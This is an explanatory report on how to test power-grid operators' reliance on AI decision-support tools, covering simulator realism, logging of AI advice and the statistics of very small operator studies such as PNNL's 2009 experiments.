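*Physical likeness* means the room, screens and controls resemble the real ones. *Correct grid behaviour* means flows and voltages respond to an action as they would on a real grid. *Psychological realism* means people notice, worry, hurry and check as they would at work.

A laptop can calculate the flows on a fictional grid well without resembling a control room, and an expensive replica of a control room is little use if its voltages move the wrong way. The physics doesn't have to be perfect, though. Bose and colleagues explain that training simulators usually recalculate the grid once a second and assume that all the generators in a connected area run at the same frequency. This leaves out the rapid swings just after a fault, but operators wouldn't see those in a real control room either, because its screens update only every few seconds.

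Simulator errors do more damage when operators can see them. *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations* (Greitzer and Podmore, 2008) describes users of a training program, PowerSimulator, who tended to blame the program when the grid blacked out for no obvious reason. In the program's early days they were sometimes right, because areas blacked out for reasons unrelated to physics. A participant in a trust study who doubts the simulated grid may ignore a tool's sound advice, and researchers could mistake this for distrust of the tool.

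Operators may not think and react realistically in a simulator, even a very realistic one. Greitzer and Podmore argue that a very realistic simulated environment makes operators' thoughts and reactions very realistic too, but their own experience gives a reason to doubt this. They often saw novices in simulators want to close a breaker just to see what would happen, while experienced operators wanted to look further first. They suspect that video games encouraged the novices. But experimenting is also a sensible way to learn when nobody can lose power, and the same novices might be far more careful on a real grid.

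### From a desktop to the working control room

| Setting | Physical likeness | Grid behaviour | Psychological realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test grid on a desktop | Ordinary screens | Correct flows on a simplified grid | Low: an unfamiliar grid, usually one person and short problems |
| PNNL's replica control room | A realistic room with operators' consoles | Depends on the grid model that researchers load | Moderate: teams can work together, but nothing real is at stake |
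| Utility's own training simulator | Can have the same software and displays as the real room | The utility's own grid, if staff keep the model current | Fairly high: familiar grid, procedures and colleagues, but with instructors watching |
| Working control room | Real | Real | Highest, unless researchers set the tasks |

For years, trainers have used a small grid model called PALCO to teach new operators how power systems behave without involving any one company's procedures. Engineers developed it from the same 118-bus grid that PNNL used for ACAT. PALCO would also suit a test of whether people understand a new display, but it is much less suitable for finding out whether they would follow a tool's advice on a grid they know.

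*Human Factors Research for a Safer, More Reliable Grid* describes PNNL's replica control room, where researchers can observe operators and replay scenarios. Replaying is an advantage because every participant can face the same overload. The room can also use models of real grids. By 2008, Greitzer and Podmore had identified several utilities whose models they could quickly get running there.

A utility's own simulator is probably the best place for a controlled test of reliance. Most utilities buy one from the company that supplies their control-room software, so it can use the same displays and grid model. Bose and colleagues compare a generic simulator to the simple flight simulators beginners use, and a replica of a utility's own system to a simulator of a particular airliner. Brazil's national grid operator used its replica to prepare staff for the 2014 World Cup and the 2016 Olympics.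 The main drawback is upkeep, because the simulator has to be updated as lines and power stations change, or it will test operators on an outdated grid.

A test can be unrealistic even in a real control room. TenneT's operators sat in their own control room, but the researchers chose their tasks.

Air traffic control offers a useful model for designing the tasks. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assesses AI agents with the regulator-certified simulator curriculum that trainee controllers in the United Kingdom have to pass. Expert instructors help to judge the results. The researchers chose this method because academic versions of the job often fail to match the real one. They measure how well software does a controller's job, not how people rely on it. Grid researchers could still borrow the idea by adding a decision-support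 tool to the practical exercises that a European TSO uses to certify its staff.

### Seven things missing from most trials

The table gives the likely direction of each error. "Too low" means a trial probably gives a lower figure than researchers would find in live work. Reliance here means reliance on any advice, right or wrong.

| Missing from the trial | Workload | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own grid | Unknown | Probably too high |
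| Colleagues and telephone calls | Probably too low | Unknown |
| Competing alarms | Probably too low | Unknown |
| Long quiet periods | Probably too low | Probably too low |
| Real consequences | Probably too low | Unknown |
| Months of experience with the tool | Probably too high | Probably too low, if the tool is usually right |
| A realistic rate of bad advice | Probably too high | Probably too low |

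These judgements rest on indirect evidence. Measuring the errors would require having the same operators use the same tool both in a simulator and on live shifts, and none of the grid studies did this.

Participants will probably find it harder to spot bad advice on an unfamiliar grid. Experiments outside the power industry support this indirectly, because people relied too much on AI advice when decisions were difficult. The ACAT participant, however, was new to the test grid and still ignored much of the tool's advice. Workload could rise because a test grid is unfamiliar, or fall because it is much smaller than most real ones.

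### Colleagues, telephone calls and a false reading

Greitzer and Podmore analyse an exercise in which four operators work through a problem by talking to each other. After a blackout, they want to reconnect two areas, West and Central, but the voltages on the two sides of an open breaker differ by more than the one kilovolt allowed. Central asks a third area, East, to raise the reactive power from one of its generators, which should raise Central's voltage. East does so three times, but Central's voltage does not change.

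Central then notices that the flow on the line from East has not changed either, although the screen shows the breakers at both ends as closed. The reliability coordinator sees the same contradiction. Staff go to inspect the breaker and find it open. A faulty switch had been sending the wrong signal, so Central had never been connected to East.

The operators eventually find another solution. An unloaded high-voltage line acts like a capacitor and raises the voltage wherever it is connected. West disconnects the line between the two areas and Central connects it, which lowers the voltage in West and raises it in Central. The operators can then join the areas safely.

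The exercise has 119 steps, and nearly all of them are speech. In more than a third, someone only calls a colleague or acknowledges a message. The operators change the grid just seven times, by adjusting the generator four times and operating breakers three times.

These numbers cannot show that communication takes up most of a real shift, because they come from a script rather than a recording. Industry experts wrote the script, according to the main text of Greitzer and Podmore's report, and an appendix calls it "hypothetical". However, the report's summary and the abstract of a related conference paper, *Naturalistic Decision Making For Power System Operators*, both refer to transcripts of operators' conversations. Since the script shows how experts expect operators to talk, the researchers' verdict that the communication was excellent applies only to the script.

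Greitzer and Podmore list 42 remarks about the state of the grid (32 about the present, nine about the future and one about the past) and mark each speaker's level of situation awareness. Their method could be more useful than the numbers, because researchers could apply it to recordings of real operators and track their situation awareness without interrupting them with a questionnaire.

The calls from the 2003 blackout are better evidence that operators depend on each other, because real operators made them. But they come from one emergency, so they don't show how much of an ordinary shift operators spend communicating. Researchers would have to time calls over many shifts to find out.

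A trial with one silent participant probably understates workload, since answering the phone takes time and attention. The ACAT trial is a partial exception because its participant had to do the jobs of three organisations at once. The effect of working alone on reliance is unknown. A colleague might question bad advice, just as the coordinator helped confirm that the reading was false. But two operators might also accept bad advice because each assumed the other had checked it.

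### Alarms, quiet hours and real consequences

In one ACAT scenario, the participant spent more than 15 minutes on a problem, partly because he was checking the tool's advice. If three other alarms had been sounding, he might have checked less or stopped using the tool. A trial without competing alarms may therefore overestimate how often operators look at advice and underestimate how often they accept it unchecked once they have looked. No grid study shows which error is larger.

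Participants in a ten-minute scenario know that something is about to go wrong. A real shift may pass without incident, and the waiting can be demanding. An operator who has watched a stable grid for seven hours may be slower to question a recommendation than one who has just started a shift, although the grid studies have not tested this.

Researchers could use existing simulators to test whether operators notice wrong advice late in a quiet shift. Bose and colleagues say that simulation drills typically cover an eight-hour shift, with demand rising and falling as it would on a normal day. A researcher could leave most of the shift uneventful and put one piece of wrong advice in the seventh hour. The obstacle is that each participant would spend a whole day producing one observation.

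The best evidence on the effect of real consequences comes from the newcomer in the Brisbane study, who rated quiet afternoons of live work as far more demanding than the end of a simulated emergency. But this is one person's rating, and the newcomer's role differed between the two settings. Personal accountability could either increase or decrease reliance.

### Months of good advice

New tools take effort to learn, so a first trial probably overstates the workload they will cause later. The ACAT participant was still getting faster on his last attempts.

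Reliance may change more slowly. Operators with a good tool might come to rely on it too much, as people did in Zhang and Reicherts's experiments, and a three-day trial would then cover only the period when they were most careful. With a poor tool, reliance could fall instead. The ACAT participant's opinion of the tool fell quickly after the first scenario, and he might have stopped opening it after a few more weeks.

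This slow change is hard to combine with a realistic rate of bad advice. Suppose a tool is wrong 1% of the time and each participant sees 20 recommendations. The chance that a participant sees at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so about four out of five would see none. Planting errors solves that problem but puts participants on their guard, which probably raises their workload and lowers their reliance on the tool.

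Real tools also fail in ways that researchers seldom simulate. A simple simulator sends perfect measurements from the same model to both the tool and the operator's screen, but in a real control room, a sensor can stick or a program can stop without anyone noticing. Greitzer and Podmore recall that before the 2003 blackout, an engineer at the Midwest's grid operator had turned off the state estimator, the software that works out the grid's current condition from measurements, and the operator at the desk did not know. Researchers could imitate this by freezing a tool's data halfway through an exercise and timing how long operators take to notice.

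### What AI4REALNET plans to measure

AI4REALNET, the European project behind TenneT's plans for two-way cooperation, covers AI advisers for railways and air traffic control as well as power grids. *AINETUS*, a presentation by the project's coordinator, Bessa, gives its budget as about €4 million and its end date as March 2027. The partners include RTE and TenneT, so the researchers can reach working operators directly.

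The protocol's 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios cover all three fields. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, some of the tests assess only the software, for example how well it recovers from simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. Others assess people's workload, trust and experience of using the tool. Participants use a program called InteractiveAI, which displays warnings and suggestions they can adopt.

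AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two validation campaigns, both in digital environments. This should make the results easy to compare, but the campaigns could leave out most of what earlier trials left out. They could also leave out time pressure. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) used the project's 118-bus version of the grid simulator Grid2Op, which simulates a week in five-minute steps. A 15-minute emergency would last three steps. If the simulation waited for each decision, participants would feel no time pressure, and their workload ratings would be hard to apply to a real emergency.

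That paper reports results for software, with no operators involved. It also shows how easily a simulator can mislead, because the same program worked with different information in two versions of the same test. As the grid's layout changed, the program recalculated how its actions would affect the flows. On the researchers' own computers it used the current layout, but on the contest platform it used a copy of the grid that the platform never updated.

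AI4REALNET does not appear to have published any results from tests with people in 2026. Of the 17 publications that CORDIS lists for the project, only TenneT's 2025 evaluation mentions a user test in its title, and its participants were the eight senior operators who already used GridOptions. Bessa's presentation schedules the integration of the software's components at RTE for April 2026, so tests with other operators may still follow. *AINETUS*, from LF Energy, which hosts the project's open-source software, acknowledges that most research on AI for grids neglects human factors and operators' trust.

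AI4REALNET has also developed software that estimates a person's stress and mental performance from the heart's electrical signals, so that an adviser could adapt to the operator. The software would need testing on live shifts. If it were trained on data from people in a simulator, its estimates might be wrong for someone responsible for a real grid, and the adviser could then change its behaviour at the wrong moment.

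### What live use would add

Records from live shifts can show whether operators open a tool when no researcher has asked them to, whether they still check its advice after six months, and how often the advice is wrong. They also cover far more decisions than simulator sessions do. Suppose a tool makes five recommendations a day and 1% of them are wrong. In a year, the control room would receive about 1,825 recommendations, about 18 of them wrong. That is enough to learn something about the room as a whole, but if 13 operators shared the work, each would receive only one or two wrong recommendations.

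Evidence from live operations can't replace simulators, because nobody should deliberately give operators bad advice on a real grid and emergencies are too rare to wait for. Bose and colleagues say a new operator can take years to experience enough emergencies to become confident. A utility might therefore have plenty of evidence about reliance during normal operations but almost none about reliance during emergencies, when it matters most.

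A live record also doesn't show what would have happened if the operator had chosen differently. A utility could get a good estimate by saving the grid's state at each decision and loading it into its training simulator. Engineers could then try the operator's action and the tool's advice from the same starting point. This works best for immediate effects, since later events would partly depend on what other people did.

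### What the logs must record

A useful log needs four things for each recommendation. The example continues the case of the operator who rejects advice because of a faulty pump.

| Record | Example | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown | 14:05: raise output at power station A by 60 megawatts | Whether the operator rejected the advice or never saw it |
| Action taken | 14:11: operator raises output at power station B instead | Whether the operator followed the advice |
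| Reason | Station A has a faulty pump | Whether the operator distrusted the tool or knew something it did not take into account |
| Outcome | 14:20: overload gone, no new violation | Whether the action was followed by an improvement |

The entry for the advice should also include the software version and the data behind the recommendation. Otherwise, engineers who investigate a mistake six months later may run a newer version and get a different answer. Outcomes also need careful interpretation, because an overload can disappear when demand falls, whatever the operator did.

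Operators' reasons for following or rejecting advice are the hardest part to collect. An operator has no time to write an explanation during an emergency, but could choose one from a short list afterwards, such as "already planned this" or "advice looked unsafe". Managers would have to avoid using the answers to discipline people. Otherwise, operators would soon learn to choose the reason that caused the least trouble, and researchers would learn very little about trust from the log.

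Some designs already produce part of this record. In the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the software receives the operator's questions, choices and feedback to learn from, and a separate function monitors how the AI behaves. Saving that information with the advice and the later state of the grid would provide most of the log. Tools that carry out several steps by themselves need a longer record, because an engineer who had only the final recommendation could see that it was wrong but not which calculation had gone wrong. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes AI agents that run grid studies and lists an auditable record of their steps as a design requirement.

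Many utilities may be far from having such logs. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said in October that most utilities "could not reconstruct" what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's assessment, and the article deals mainly with forecasting demand and planning maintenance, so control-room records could be better or worse.

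*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure as utilities use more AI. To find out whether control-room operators had come to depend on a tool, an auditor would need to see what they did when it was wrong or unavailable.

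## What can be concluded from one, seven or eight participants?

Testing a few operators can reveal a common design fault and, if done carefully, can show whether a tool changes how those particular people work. It can't show how often operators in general would follow bad advice. Good planning gets more information from a small group, but no statistical method can replace data from operators who weren't tested.

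### Seven operators and two new displays

In PNNL's 2009 experiments, Greitzer and colleagues compared operators who had a new display with operators who did not. The first display was a map that coloured the lines that each possible failure would overload, including failures of two lines at once. Operators without the map had a table of possible failures. The second display, the Phasor State Estimator, used fast, precisely timed sensors to detect wrong readings from the field. Operators without it had only the ordinary simulator.

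All seven professionals took part in both experiments, starting with the map. Each had up to five minutes to study a briefing and then worked alone on a laptop with a second monitor. Two experts watched the recordings and answered 11 questions about how fast and how well each operator recognised the situation, found the relevant clues, explained the problem and acted on it. They answered each question on a five-point scale from "far below average" to "far above average" and also gave an overall mark out of ten.

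| | Map of contingencies | Phasor State Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratings in all four areas | Higher without the tool | Higher with the tool |
| Overall difference, first expert | *p* = 0.17 | *p* = 0.19 |
| Overall difference, second expert | *p* = 1.00 | *p* = 0.35 |

None of the overall differences was statistically significant. Greitzer and colleagues suggest that the participants were too few and had too little training. They also think the map scenario confused operators who were used to training exercises in which an instructor sets off an emergency. In this scenario nothing failed, and the operators were supposed to protect the grid against failures that had not happened yet.

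The estimator's better results may also be partly due to practice, because the operators were more used to unfamiliar software by the second experiment.

### The safest grid came from someone without the map

Two operators' decisions show why groups this small are hard to compare. The map scenario began with two lines out of service. The worst next failure would be losing both lines between Farlie and Grange, which would load another line to 170% of its limit.

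Participant 6 had the map, learned to use it with little instruction and correctly identified this danger. They cut output at Farlie by 300 megawatts, raised it at a station called Doyle and imported power from outside. These steps helped, but the overloaded line would still have reached 150%, and a second line would now have reached about 130%. The participant had avoided starting the gas turbines, explaining that at work "you always got questioned" for doing so.

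Participant 5, who had no map, opened the table of contingencies, closed it after a few seconds and never noticed the Farlie–Grange danger. Worried about losing the Farlie power station, the operator started two other power stations and cut power to some customers. Those actions happened to protect against the Farlie–Grange failure too, and left the grid more secure than any other participant's actions did.

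Participant 5 already knew the fictional grid. In a group of three, one person's advantage can easily outweigh any effect of a display. The researchers surveyed participants about their experience before the experiments to check whether the groups were similar, but with seven people they could have done little about a difference.

### A test that could not reach significance

Greitzer and colleagues do not give the group sizes, but their results show that in each experiment four operators had the tool and three did not. They report a rank correlation of 0.40 for the group with the map, which is impossible among three people, and a rank correlation of 0.87 for the group without the estimator, which is impossible among four. Their test scores also fit a split of four and three.

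They compared the groups with a rank test. The exact version of this test ranks all seven operators from best to worst and calculates how likely a split at least as extreme as the observed one would be if the tool made no difference. There are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven ranks belong to the group without the tool. In the two most extreme results, those three operators come first or last. The smallest possible two-sided *p*-value, if nobody ties, is therefore 2/35, or 0.057.

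Even if every operator with a tool had outperformed every operator without it, an exact test would have given a p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. The lack of a significant difference is therefore almost no evidence about whether the displays work.

One more operator in the smaller group would have made a significant result just possible. Eight operators can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, which gives a minimum p-value of 0.029. PNNL's plan, published in April 2009, called for two groups of six, which allows 924 arrangements and a minimum p-value of 0.002. The plan also included a half-day class on the simulator and the fictional grid, and allowed research staff to fill in if too few professionals came.

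The researchers reported three differences as significant at the looser threshold of 0.1. One expert rated operators without the map better at recognising the situation, and one rated operators with the estimator better at both recognising the situation and finding clues. The reported *p*-values, 0.08 and 0.10, come from an approximation that works poorly with seven people. An exact test that allows for the tied ratings gives *p*-values between 0.11 and 0.14, so none of the three differences is significant even at 0.1.

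The researchers ran 16 significance tests, covering four areas, two experts and two displays. At a threshold of 0.1, one or two would probably have passed by luck even if neither display had any effect.

The same problem affects the correlations between the four areas of performance. Greitzer and colleagues wanted to know whether operators who recognise a situation well also explain it and act on it well, as their model of decision-making predicts. They mark many perfect rank correlations as significant at 0.05. But three people can be ranked in only six orders, and two of those give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, so the two-sided *p*-value is 2/6, or 0.33. With four people it is 2/24, or 0.083, still above 0.05.

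### Two experts, two verdicts

The two experts' ratings agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66 overall, 0.52 for the map and 0.72 for the estimator. Their disagreement affected the results. The first expert tended to rate operators without the map higher, while the second saw no overall difference. Greitzer and colleagues recommend training raters better and adding more objective measures. Hiding each operator's group from the raters would also help, but it would be difficult because the recordings show the operator's screen.

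The researchers report *p* < 0.001 for all three correlations. With seven operators, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at 0.05, so they must have counted each operator's many ratings as separate observations, which makes the agreement look much more certain than it is.

The 11 questions also did not provide 11 independent measurements. Greitzer and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to related questions move together. For the first expert it was exactly 1 in seven of eight cases. An operator this expert rated as fast therefore got an equally high rating for correctness. The researchers took the high values as evidence that their questions were reliable and their model sound. It seems at least as likely that the expert formed one general impression of each operator and repeated it.

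### If none of eight operators makes a mistake

Suppose a study of GridOptions had included one wrong recommendation and all eight operators had rejected it. This could easily happen even if operators followed such advice fairly often, so a utility could not conclude that its operators would never follow it.

If a share *q* of all operators would follow the advice, the chance that eight randomly chosen operators all reject it is (1 − *q*)⁸. That chance is 5% when *q* is 31%, which is the one-sided 95% upper limit. Any lower rate makes eight rejections more likely, so a rate of 20% or 30% remains believable.

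*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the general formula for early drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. With *n* patients and no cases, the 95% upper limit on the side effect's true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Operators tested, none of whom follows the advice | Highest rate still believable |
|---|---|
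| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless because a small trial found no harm. The warning applies even more strongly to a tool that could contribute to a blackout, because a utility is unlikely to accept knowing only that fewer than a third of its operators would follow dangerous advice.

If one of the eight had followed the advice, the upper limit would rise to 47%. These limits assume that the researchers chose the operators at random and that the wrong recommendation was typical. If they tested volunteers with a mistake that was easy to spot, the true rate in the control room could be higher than the limit.

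At TenneT, where the eight operators were the tool's only users, the formula would matter only for future users.

### Eighty trials are not eighty people

Giving eight operators ten trials each would produce 80 observations, but the later trials would partly repeat what the first one showed. An operator who checks advice carefully in one trial will probably do so in the next.

Educational researchers have the same problem when they test whole classes, because students with the same teacher tend to have similar results. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a formula for it, called the design effect:

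design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

For operators, *m* is the number of trials each person completes and ρ is the correlation between trials by the same person. It is 0 if these trials are no more alike than trials by different operators, and 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative about the average operator.

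If ρ is 0.5, ten trials each give a design effect of 5.5. The 80 observations are then worth 80/5.5, or about 15.

| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Equivalent independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 15 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 16 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 32 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 80 |

With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, eight operators can never provide more than the equivalent of 8/0.5 = 16 independent observations, however many trials they complete. Increasing the number of trials per operator from 10 to 100 would take much more of their time and add the equivalent of about one observation. Spreading the original 80 trials over 20 operators would more than double the information.

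The 0.5 is an assumption, because the grid studies have not recorded reliance in a way that would let anyone calculate ρ. If ρ were only 0.1, the 80 trials would be worth 42 observations. If ρ were 1, repeated trials with the same operator would add nothing. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes this point about patients who share a doctor's practice, noting that if they are all identical, there is no advantage in measuring more than one. Similarly, if an operator always followed the tool, further trials would add no information after the first.

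### When more trials do help

Extra trials are valuable when each measurement is noisy. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019), in *Power contours*, separate two sources of variation. People differ from each other, with a standard deviation σ_b, and each person also varies from one trial to the next, with a standard deviation σ_w. If everyone completes *k* trials, the standard deviation of people's averages is

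√(σ_b² + σ_w²/*k*)

More trials reduce the second term but not the first. Baker and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which 38 people responded about 51 milliseconds more slowly when a signal appeared where they weren't looking for it. This delay varied by 41 milliseconds between people, while a single person's responses varied by 151 milliseconds.

With eight such people, ten trials each would give the average delay a standard error of about 22 milliseconds. Two hundred trials each would reduce it to 15, but no number of trials would bring it below 14.5, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which eight people took part.

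In all eight data sets that Baker and colleagues examined, people varied more from trial to trial than they differed from each other. In the reaction-time experiment, a study of eight people with more than 50 trials each would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting the delay. That is encouraging for small studies, but the effect was large and well established, and each trial took only moments. A grid scenario takes ten minutes or more, so 50 scenarios would take each operator more than eight hours.

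Averaging many trials can also mislead if behaviour changes during them. Another data set covers 504 people who chose cards from four decks, two of which paid better overall. They mostly preferred the bad decks for the first 20 trials and learned to choose the good ones later. Their average over about the first 60 trials looked like guessing because the two tendencies cancelled out. An operator who checks every recommendation in the first week and almost none by the sixth would produce an equally misleading average.

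### Why a few people can find a fault

The strongest case for small studies is that some questions don't require an average. If a fault in a display affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, found that their model fitted 11 software studies well. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, estimates that testing with one user typically has a 31% chance of finding a given problem. At that rate, five users would find about 84% of the problems, so he recommends several small tests over one large one.

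| Share of users affected | Found with 1 participant | With 7 | With 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 31% | 31% | 93% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 52% | 57% |
| 1% | 1% | 7% | 8% |

The 2009 experiments were much more successful by this standard. The operators asked for a map that showed voltage problems and overloads in different colours, ranked the contingencies by severity and did not open with every contingency selected. They also wanted the estimator to have a louder, more noticeable alarm. The developers could act on these requests without knowing whether seven people represented the whole industry. Similarly, the single participant in the 2022 trial of ACAT was enough to show that it should identify substations by name.

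But the formula gives an average, and individual groups vary a lot. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) describes a test with 60 users, from which the researcher drew many random groups. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%.

The formula also assumes that every participant has the same chance of encountering the fault. If only reliability coordinators would notice a certain problem, all seven operators in the 2009 experiments could have missed it, since none had done that job. *p* is also zero for any fault that the test scenarios don't trigger.

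Rare faults are the main worry in a control room. A study with eight participants would probably miss a problem that affects one operator in a hundred, but at a large utility someone would eventually run into it, possibly during a storm.

### Why reliance needs more people

One occurrence is enough to prove that a fault exists. Similarly, if one operator follows a seeded error, that proves the error can mislead a professional.

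A utility deciding whether to install the tool also needs to know how often this would happen. Suppose two of eight operators follow a wrong recommendation. If 10% of all operators would follow it, the chance of exactly two in a sample of eight is 15%. If 40% would, the chance is 21%. The result hardly helps to distinguish between these rates, although a utility might accept the tool with some extra training at 10% and reject it at 40%.

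Reliance also depends on the situation. An operator might reject bad advice about a familiar line and accept it about an unfamiliar one, so an estimate of reliance has to cover a range of problems as well as a range of people. If eight operators all see the same seeded error, researchers learn only how they respond to that error. Giving each operator a different error would test more problems, but then a missed error could be due to either the person or the problem.

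### The case for studying people one at a time

Some psychologists object to the idea that a small sample is a poor one. *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) argues that an experiment should look for regular patterns within each person, and that estimating a population average is usually less important. If a pattern appears clearly in one person and then in a second and a third, each new person serves as a replication of the experiment.

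Smith and Little point out that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered how quickly people forget by testing only himself, and that his result has held up for more than a century. Researchers who study vision often test two or three people, and their field has not had the widespread replication failures of other parts of psychology. In *Less Is More*, Normand (2016) argues that psychologists' reliance on comparing groups is perhaps their most fundamental problem.

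Seven operators tested thoroughly could teach us more than 70 who each answered a questionnaire. Small samples work in vision research because researchers can measure exactly how bright a light must be before someone sees it, and healthy people differ fairly little. But trust can't be measured that exactly, and the participants in the 2009 study differed so much that one found the worst danger while another missed it and still did better.

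An experiment on individuals might prove that a certain warning makes each of seven operators check advice more carefully. That result would be valuable, but the utility would not know how many of its other operators would still let a dangerous recommendation through despite the warning.

### Randomised trials with one operator

A single operator can provide good evidence about how a tool affects that operator. Researchers prepare pairs of equally difficult scenarios and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether the operator has the tool in the first scenario or the second. They then compare the scores within each pair.

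Tossing a coin once for each of seven pairs has 2⁷, or 128, possible outcomes. If the tool makes no difference, the chance that the operator does better with it in every pair, or worse in every pair, is 2/128, or 1.6%. So one person with seven randomised pairs can produce a significant result, which the seven people in the 2009 experiments could not, but the result applies only to that person.

The 2022 ACAT trial also had seven pairs, but the two conditions were supposed to alternate, and the effect of practice was mixed up with the effect of the tool. If a coin toss assigns the conditions, operators still improve with practice, but the improvement is as likely to favour one condition as the other, and the calculation above allows for that.

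This design needs comparable scenarios and enough training beforehand that learning does not mask the tool's effect. It works badly if operators remember the tool's solutions and reuse them when working without it. Researchers also cannot infer from it whether another operator would behave the same way.

### Crossover designs

In a crossover study, every operator works both with and without the tool, and half start with it. Suppose the first block of scenarios takes 600 seconds without the tool, practice saves 60 seconds in the second block, and the tool saves 30 seconds.

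| Group | Without the tool | With the tool | Apparent effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool first | 540 seconds | 570 seconds | 30 seconds slower |
| Tool second | 600 seconds | 510 seconds | 90 seconds faster |
| Average | 570 seconds | 540 seconds | 30 seconds faster |

Either group alone would give a wrong answer, but the average recovers the true 30 seconds.

Comparing people with themselves also takes far fewer participants. According to *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, about average in psychology, requires roughly 100 people in each of two separate groups, but only about 50 in total if everyone works in both conditions. If each operator's scores are very consistent, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two conditions, the effect is twice as large relative to the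 variation in the differences between conditions, and about 15 people are enough. Averaging scores over several scenarios per condition is one way to make them this consistent.

A well-organised study could realistically recruit fifteen operators, but not 200. Seven or eight would be enough to detect only a large effect.

A crossover cannot fully correct for what people learn from the tool itself. If operators who start with the tool remember some of its methods and later work 20 seconds faster without it, their time without the tool falls to 520 seconds, and the average measured benefit is only 20 seconds. A break of several weeks might help them forget the methods, but they could also forget how to use the simulator. Trust is even harder to reset, because an operator who has seen a tool fail will not regard it as new a month later.

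### Multilevel and Bayesian models

A multilevel model estimates the average effect of a tool and how much that effect varies between operators. It accounts for which trials came from which person, so 80 trials do not count as 80 people. It also moves extreme estimates towards the others, on the assumption that they are partly luck. For example, if a tool saves most operators about 30 seconds but one operator seems to save 120 based on only three trials, the model lowers that operator's estimate.

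The model needs several trials from each person and a reasonable number of people to do this well. Eight operators give only a rough idea of how much operators vary. If the standard deviation among the eight is 20 seconds, the standard deviation among all operators could easily be from 13 to 41 seconds. The software will still produce a precise-looking estimate for a "typical operator", which readers may trust too much.

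A Bayesian model combines the new results with what researchers believed beforehand. This lets them use evidence from earlier studies, but with few participants the estimate depends heavily on the starting belief. Suppose again that none of eight operators follows a wrong recommendation. One researcher knew almost nothing beforehand, so she starts as though one of two earlier operators had followed such a recommendation. Adding the eight new operators gives her an estimate of one in ten, or 10%. A colleague who is worried by results from other industries starts as though four of eight earlier operators had followed it, and his estimate is four in 16, or 25%.

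Neither has made a mistake. They need to publish their starting beliefs, ideally before they collect data, so readers can see how much of the answer came from the eight operators. If a tool's developer chose an optimistic starting belief after seeing the results, the calculation would only reflect that optimism.

### One protocol, several control centres

If eight control centres each tested eight operators in the same way, researchers would have 64 participants, and no centre would have to release more people than TenneT did. A shared protocol like the one AI4REALNET has written would make this easier.

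The 64 operators would not be fully independent, because colleagues share training, procedures and stories about which software to avoid. With a correlation of 0.1 between operators at the same centre, the design effect is 1.7, so 64 operators provide about as much information as 38 independent ones, still far more than eight would.

The centres would have to use the same version of the tool, equally difficult scenarios, the same seeded errors and the same definition of following advice. This takes some work because a natural remedy on one grid may be forbidden on another. According to *Teams in Small Organizations*, studying workplace teams in several organisations gives a larger sample and more general results, but also introduces differences, such as in organisational culture, that researchers cannot control.

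Differences between centres can be useful if the protocol records them. If operators at seven centres reject a seeded error and those at the eighth accept it, researchers can look for a reason in that centre's training or procedures. With only eight centres, they will often find several plausible reasons and no way to choose between them. Pooling the centres' data also cannot correct a mistake common to all of them, such as using a seeded error that is too easy to spot.

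In a follow-up to the 2009 work, *Contingency Visualization for Real-Time Decision Support in Grid Operation*, operators compared contingency displays during a training class for the western American grid. If such classes used the same protocol each time, their combined sample would gradually grow larger than any single study could recruit.

### Publishing the raw data

Publishing each participant's results is easy and would make small studies much more useful. The experts' answers to the 11 questions in the 2009 experiments come to 308 numbers, few enough to print on a page. Anyone could use them to run an exact test, see how far the two experts disagreed about each operator and combine the results with those of a later study. Baker and colleagues could reanalyse eight experiments only because they had the results of individual trials, and they published their own analysis scripts so that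 others could check the work.

The data from a reliance study should include the full log of advice and actions, with a code that links trials by the same person, because individual acceptance rates can't be recovered from an average for eight operators.

Privacy is hard to protect in a group of seven, because a job title and an age range may be enough for colleagues to recognise someone, especially if there was only one chief system operator. Researchers could leave out such details or share them only with people who agree to keep them confidential. They also have to ask for permission before the study, because operators who are asked afterwards may reasonably refuse to have their mistakes published.

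Raw data can reveal an error in the analysis, but can't supply a measurement that nobody took.
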